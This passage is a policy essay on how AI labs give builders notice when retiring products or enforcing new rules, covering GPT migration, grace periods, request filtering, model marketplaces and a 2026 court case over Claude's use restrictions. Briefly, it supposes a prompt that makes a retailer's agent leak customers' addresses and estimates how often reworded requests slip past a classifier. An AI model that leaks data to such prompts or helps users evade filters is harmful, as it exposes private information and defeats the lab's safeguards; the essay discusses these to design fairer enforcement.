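Suppose the charity also has a public GPT for tenants. Its instructions and its guide to housing law would move to a plugin in minutes. But if the GPT uses a custom action to send repair requests to the council, someone has to rebuild that connection, perhaps as a server using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give AI models access to outside tools. Until then, the plugin is what Januschewsky calls an assistant without hands, and can explain a tenant's rights but can't send repair requests.

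OpenAI had also recommended custom actions to plugin developers in its 2023 email. A developer who followed that advice and still wants the connection to work has to rebuild it for the second time in three years.

Migrating early also has a drawback: the original GPT keeps working until the retirement date, but it becomes read-only once the builder migrates it. If the charity migrates in October and finds in November that the GPT gives the wrong notice period for evictions, it can correct the plugin but not the GPT that tenants are still using. Builders with many users therefore have a reason to migrate late, which leaves them less time to test the plugin and tell people about it.

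In a managed workspace, a GPT's creator or an administrator can migrate it, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, but its users can't, even if the creator has lost interest. Many apps and browser extensions stay in use long after their developers stop updating them, and the same is probably true of GPTs. OpenAI said in January 2024 that people had made more than 3 million GPTs, but it hasn't said how many the retirement affects.

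### Complaints about access

On OpenAI's community forum, the thread "OpenAI's Custom GPT -> plugin migration raises access concerns" had 44 replies by 16 October and 112 by 18 November. The complaint has persisted, though the reply count doesn't measure how many builders share it. OpenAI's own *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* supports the concern, warning that access to a public GPT doesn't guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it.

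The link on the charity's leaflets will stop working on the retirement date. The charity has to share the plugin again, and some tenants may not be able to use plugins on their accounts. A small business that found its clients through a public GPT has the same problem and may have no way to contact the people who used it, because builders can't see their users' conversations.

Publishing the plugin can mean another review, because a GPT's past acceptance doesn't carry over. Similarly, an old iPhone app has to meet all of Apple's current requirements at its next update. One builder complained on a forum that OpenAI had rejected a plugin for accepting medical information while listing similar ones. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but the complaint shows that migrating a GPT can involve more than transferring its parts.

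OpenAI defends the change by saying that plugins combine instructions with the tools and information a task needs. A single package that works in ChatGPT and Codex is also simpler to maintain than a separate GPT for every purpose. These are good reasons to build new projects as plugins, but weaker reasons to switch off a GPT that contains only instructions and already works. Running two systems side by side does cost money, though, as Google argued about Manifest V2. The migration tool makes OpenAI's position more reasonable for simple GPTs, but does little for those that depend on custom actions or a public audience.

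Some companies have handled similar retirements more harshly, and others more gently. Microsoft removed GPTs and their data from its consumer assistant on 14 July 2024 and told people to copy out their GPTs' instructions by hand, according to its *End of support for Copilot GPTs in Copilot Pro*. Google plans to replace Gems, its version of custom GPTs, with skills no sooner than 1 March 2027 for businesses and 1 June 2027 for education customers. Gems still work in the meantime.

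Builders gain some portability from the move to skills. A custom GPT worked only inside ChatGPT, but Google and Microsoft base their skills on the same file format, and Anthropic's Claude also accepts skill files. The next time a lab retires a product, a builder who keeps the instructions in such a file could take them to another company's assistant, but would probably still have to rebuild the audience and the connections to outside services.

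## Which app-store practices carry over to AI labs

AI labs give builders between one day and six months of notice, depending on the change, while Google Play usually gives existing apps at least 30 days to meet a new rule.

Labs could treat builders the same way. New builders would follow a new rule from the day it is announced, existing builders would get at least 30 days, and the lab would move faster only against serious harm. This grace period makes sense if builders planned around the old rule, a short delay does little harm, the builder can fix the product, and the lab can check the fix. Most apps meet these conditions fairly well, but AI products vary much more, as these four invented examples show.

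| Product | What changes |
|---|---|
| A companion chatbot on a lab's API, which people talk to for company | The builder must keep out users under 18 |
| A security-testing agent that attacks its customers' own networks to find weaknesses | The builder must hold written permission from each network's owner |
| An agent tool that runs on its users' flat-fee subscriptions | The subscriptions no longer cover outside tools |
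| An open-weight model that a translation firm has downloaded and fine-tuned | The model's developer publishes a stricter use policy |

### What builders rely on

An app developer can point to the store's approval, but most builders on AI models never get one. OpenAI stopped requiring review and registration of API products in 2022, so when the tenants' charity signed up on a web page, nobody at the lab had to look at its assistant. The builder can rely only on the policy's wording and on months of uninterrupted service. Relying on the wording is fair, but uninterrupted service is much weaker evidence that the lab allows the product, because the lab may never have noticed it.

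The companion chatbot has a good claim to time to comply, since the policy allowed it, its builder hired people on that basis, and its users have come to depend on it. In a similar case in October 2025, Google gave apps offering dating, matchmaking or real-money gambling 90 days to start blocking minors with tools in its developer console.

The security tester may have booked work months ahead, but a careful one has little to change, because labs have been adding rules on hacking since at least 2025 and reputable testers get written permission anyway. If the lab's terms always barred automated logins, the subscription tool has the weakest formal claim to a grace period. But a lab that also gave out a toolkit for building such tools, as Anthropic did, has come close to approving them. The translation firm doesn't need a grace period, because it relied on a licence that the developer probably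 can't rewrite.

Builders also can't rely on a common industry standard. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared 30 developers' policies and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them and Reka's had 15, and only eight of the 30 policies mentioned medical advice. The labs have rewritten many of these policies since, but these differences mean a product one lab bans may be acceptable to another. Time to move to another lab may be more useful to a builder than time to comply.

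### What a month's delay costs

A month is a long time to leave a companion chatbot running if it is harming a 14-year-old. The lab can keep the product available while the builder adds an age check, and in the meantime make the model more cautious with anyone who mentions school or gives a young age. This misses some children but protects many others from the first day.

The security-testing agent is a harder case. Suppose it runs 200 tests a day, and in one test out of 10,000 the customer is attacking somebody else's network. The chance of at least one such attack over 30 days is about 45 percent. If the likely victim is a shop whose website goes down for an hour, the lab can wait. If it could be a hospital, the average harm per day used in the earlier model of grace periods is a poor guide, because almost all the harm comes from one rare event.

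A partial exemption suits this case. The builder could keep testing for existing customers while it collects their permissions, but would need permission from new customers immediately. Google Play similarly hides an outdated app from new users but keeps it available to existing ones.

With the subscription tool, the lab itself bears the cost of waiting. In the earlier example of 1,000 subscribers, 20 heavy users cost the lab $18,800 a month more than it collected in fees. A lab can reasonably refuse to take that loss forever, but it can afford it for a month, or cap the heaviest users in the meantime. It has no safety reason to give only a day's notice.

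### Who can fix the product and who can check it

The companion chatbot's builder can add an age check but can't retrain the model. If the chatbot flirts with a user who has just mentioned homework, the problem may come from the model, as it did in most of the GPT violations that Rodriguez and colleagues found. The lab can then fix the model without any builder submitting an update. Google can't rewrite a dating app, so it has to ask the developer to change it and wait for the new version.

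Labs should therefore make the repairs that only they can make, and ask builders for the rest. But a lab's repair can also do damage. For example, making a model more cautious about romance may also make its replies cold to a widower who talks to it about his wife. So a lab that changes its model should announce that change as well as the new rule, early enough for builders to test the new version before it replaces the old one.

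The subscription tool can't be changed to comply, because the lab has banned what made it attractive. uBlock Origin's developer was in the same position. Extra time doesn't help the tool comply, but it lets users find another way to pay or another tool.

Even a lab that can read every request cannot check every rule from the requests alone. The transcript of an authorised attack on a network may be identical to that of a criminal one, so the lab has to ask for the permission letters and verify a sample. Age checks happen on the builder's own website before the first message reaches the lab, so the lab doesn't see them. The lab can easily recognise subscription logins, at least until a tool disguises itself. Checking the translation firm's copy requires a visit to its office.

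Klyman warns that acceptable use policies are difficult to enforce, that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them, and that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and other beneficial users. For example, a filter that can't distinguish security testers from attackers will probably block both.

Google Play's approach suits the companion chatbot with little change, provided the lab acts on the worst conversations in the meantime. It suits the security tester only if the lab places limits on new customers. For the subscription tool, the lab should base the period on how long users need to leave, which may be longer than a repair would take.

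### Can a lab block requests instead of removing products?

An app store can do little about a single misuse of an installed app, but an AI lab can refuse one request and answer the next.

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed measures a lab could take when a released model turns out to be dangerous. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises them. A lab can restrict particular users, limit how often they call the model, remove a capability, forbid a use or, at the extreme, shut the model down in an emergency, and it can combine these steps. It also has to decide in advance what would trigger each step, and keep logs good enough to detect those triggers. The proposal concerned models, but the same steps work for a single product.

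Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, ten of them harmful, and the lab has a classifier that blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and 0.5 percent of harmless ones. The classifier will block nine or ten harmful requests a day and about 500 harmless ones. That is far better than closing the assistant, which would block all 100,000.

A filter can't replace delisting when most of a product's traffic is abusive. Suppose the product is a "nudify" service, and 90,000 of its 100,000 daily requests are abusive. The same classifier would let 4,500 of them through every day. Closing the service would stop those and block only 10,000 legitimate requests a day, many of which people could make elsewhere.

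A determined user can also reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 percent. The lab can cut off a user after several refusals, but only if the builder sends an ID for each user. Otherwise the lab sees a single account and has to either ignore the abuse or restrict all the builder's users.

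Some breaches, such as a missing permission letter, don't show up in any request. Filtering requests will do little to make a builder produce the letter, so the lab needs the power to suspend the account. If a product is banned, blocking all its requests without closing the account would also be unkind to its builder, who would keep paying staff and answering complaints about a fault that nobody had explained.

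Blocking individual requests removes much of the need for delisting, but the lab can still tighten its filters without warning builders. It could reduce this problem by naming the relevant rule in every refusal. It could also run a new filter on whatever requests it still has from the previous week, and warn any builder whose ordinary traffic the filter would refuse noticeably more often.

### When the product is a file

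None of this works on downloaded weights, and the sites that distribute them have cruder tools. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) identifies four practices at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai: making a model harder to reach, attaching custom licences, adding safety features, and developing policy in public. The sites seemed reluctant to act against any model with a possible good use, and generally preferred steps short of removal.

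A site can, for example, turn off the box that lets visitors try a model on its page, or require people to register before downloading the model. GitHub's malware policy is the closest match to a lab blocking requests. During an attack, GitHub can stop a program from fetching a file automatically while still letting people download it by hand.

These measures lose their effect once someone has the file. Gorwa and Veale suggest that a form asking for contact details may be "friction theatre" if nobody verifies them. Hugging Face's staff couldn't find a gate that would limit GPT-4chan to researchers. In 2019, the maker of DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, withdrew it. GitHub removed copies of the code, but several imitations were still on the site in autumn 2023.

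Licences don't help much either. One family of licences that Hugging Face promoted forbids users to make realistic images of people without declaring them artificial. To enforce that term, a site has to decide what counts as realistic for models that other people have altered, and the original licensor has no duty to help. Gorwa and Veale conclude that a site relying on such licences still has to moderate content, but at greater expense and less consistently.

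A fair grace period depends on whether the product is a downloaded file or a hosted service. When a site removes a file, people who already have it lose only updates and a convenient link, while users of a removed hosted product lose access entirely. Removal at short notice is therefore easier to justify for a file, but it also does less good because existing copies still work.

### A customer-service agent under three new demands

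Suppose that since 2025 a furniture retailer has used an agent built on a lab's API. The agent answers customers' questions, looks up their addresses to rearrange deliveries, and offers refunds, which are larger when a customer sounds angry.

The lab then announces that agents must tell people they are talking to an AI. A few months later, it bans using a person's apparent emotions to decide what to offer them. After that, it learns that a stranger has found a prompt that makes the agent reveal other customers' addresses. The table lists terms that would follow from the reasoning above.

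| | Disclosure rule | Ban on using emotions | Leaked addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 days | 60 days, but no use in new products meanwhile | None beforehand, and an explanation within a day |
| Sanction | The lab adds the disclosure to the agent's first message, and suspends the account only if the retailer removes it | The lab refuses requests to score emotions, and everything else keeps working | The lab stops the agent from looking up addresses |
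| Appeal | Before the deadline, with the agent still running | Before the deadline, with the clock stopped until the lab answers | Afterwards, with a person replying in two working days |

The disclosure is one sentence, but the retailer may need a lawyer to approve it and translators to put it into six languages. If doing this overnight would cost $20,000, the cost falls with a time constant of ten days, and each day without the disclosure does $200 of harm, the earlier model gives a best notice period of about 23 days, so 30 days leaves a small margin. The lab can check for the disclosure by reading the agent's first message, though it should accept a clear notice on the retailer's website instead. If the retailer appeals, it will probably be over whether that notice is clear enough. The agent can stay on while the lab decides, because nobody is in enough danger to justify switching it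 off.

The ban on using emotions takes longer because managers have to agree on a new refund policy before it can go into the agent's instructions. The retailer then has to test the new instructions on old conversations. The lab shouldn't penalise the retailer for refunds it gave before the ban. If the retailer has an order that keeps older policies in force, as OpenAI's business agreement has allowed, it may be able to wait until renewal to comply.

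The builder's best question for the lab is whether the ban applies when a customer writes "I am furious". The lab should pause the builder's deadline while it considers the question, which Google did not do in its 2018 review of text-message apps. It should grant extensions only to builders who have explained what their agent does and what they still have to change.

Each hour the leak continues may expose another address, so the lab has to act first. Each address look-up is a separate step that the model requests, so the lab can block those look-ups without switching off the agent, and customers can still ask about sofas. The lab should send the retailer the conversations involved, because the retailer has to find the people affected and may have a legal duty to report the breach.

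The restriction should also end after, say, seven days unless the lab renews it with written reasons. Otherwise an emergency measure can become permanent because nobody lifts it. The lab shouldn't count the incident towards closing the retailer's account unless the retailer had ignored warnings about the same weakness. Even under this rough procedure, Anthropic would have told Belo, the firm whose 60 employees lost Claude, which rule it thought Belo had broken.

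### Notice and the people it helps

Announcing a new rule also alerts abusers. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, Gorwa and Veale found a user who had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites, in case the site removed them. Civitai later added Vault, a feature that lets people keep access to models the site has deleted.

This objection is right for downloadable files. If a site gave a month's notice before banning models of real people, users could spend that month downloading them, so the site should remove the files first and hear appeals afterwards. An abuser can collect much less from a hosted product. Users of a banned chatbot can save its past answers but can't download the chatbot itself, and the lab can watch for a surge in use during the notice period. The lab can also announce a rule without disclosing how it detects breaches.

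### Exceptions for safety

Every promise to give notice needs an exception for emergencies, and the company making the promise usually decides what counts as an emergency. A lab could therefore skip the notice for any inconvenient product by calling it unsafe.

The public record on retirements is fairly reassuring, because OpenAI did not give safety or compliance as the reason for any of the more than 20 API retirements and changes it announced between April 2025 and July 2026. The record contains little about blocked requests and suspended accounts, where outsiders can't see the lab's reasons and exceptions are probably much more common.

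A lab could narrow the exception by writing down, each time, what the danger is and why a smaller step wouldn't be enough. An American procurement law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, already requires this of government agencies that want to exclude a supplier. The head of the agency must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. In an urgent case, the agency can act first, but must give the supplier notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable. Labs could also report how often they used the exception each year, so that a lab that used it thousands of times would face questions about it.

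### Labs that compete with their builders

Klyman found that AI developers also use acceptable use policies to keep out competitors and particular industries. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf and OpenClaw has led builders to suspect that access decisions can serve the same purpose. Builders might therefore doubt that any procedure run by a lab would be fair to its rivals, and a lab might not see why it should give a rival time to take its customers.

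Labs also have a reason to be too lenient. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and difficulty coordinating with other companies among the obstacles to correcting a released model. A lab that restricts a large customer's product faces the same pressures, because it loses revenue and the customer may take the product to another lab.

Labs could partly guard against favoring their own products by requiring them to meet a new rule on the same date as everyone else's. If a lab limits outside agents because it says they use too much computing, its own coding agent should face the same limit. The staff who decide appeals could also work separately from the people who sell the competing product. Neither measure would stop a lab from writing a rule that happens to suit its own design, and no general law requires labs to adopt either one for builders who use their APIs. A builder that competes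 with its supplier should therefore keep a tested alternative to the supplier's model.

### Customers who fear the lab's reach

An AI lab's ability to refuse a single request can worry customers whose requests might be refused. In 2026 that worry became the subject of a court case.

Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to relax those terms, and on 3 March the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, including the 2018 procurement act. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion under that act by two votes to one.

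According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the department had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas military operation, so the department couldn't be sure the model would work when needed.

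The act defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone could "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this applied only to hostile actors, but the majority held that it depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, thinks the ruling turns open contract terms into a security threat. Judge Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, writing that on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable would count as a risk.

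In August, Judge Rita Lin of a California court had ruled that the parallel designation under the other law was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports her finding that the company's products weren't a meaningful threat to national security. The appeals court, by contrast, accepted that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the exclusion.

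On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 the court has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advises AI companies to treat the dispute as a warning about the risks in government contracts.

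The ruling concerns what a government agency may refuse to buy, and gives private customers no new rights. But a hospital could have the same worry about a model that its supplier can restrict at any time. Clear notice would ease part of that worry. A lab could promise a week's warning before tightening filters on the hospital's account, except in listed emergencies, and could answer in writing when the hospital asks whether a planned use is allowed. Written answers should remove the kind of uncertainty seen in the unresolved question about the overseas operation.

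Notice wouldn't have settled the main dispute, because the department objected to the restrictions themselves. But its own timetable is a good argument for grace periods, because the department allowed itself up to six months to stop using a product it considered a danger to national security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the opinion, reports that the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most.

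A customer that can't accept any vendor access or control can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as the translation firm does. It then has to find and stop misuse itself, including misuse by its own staff.
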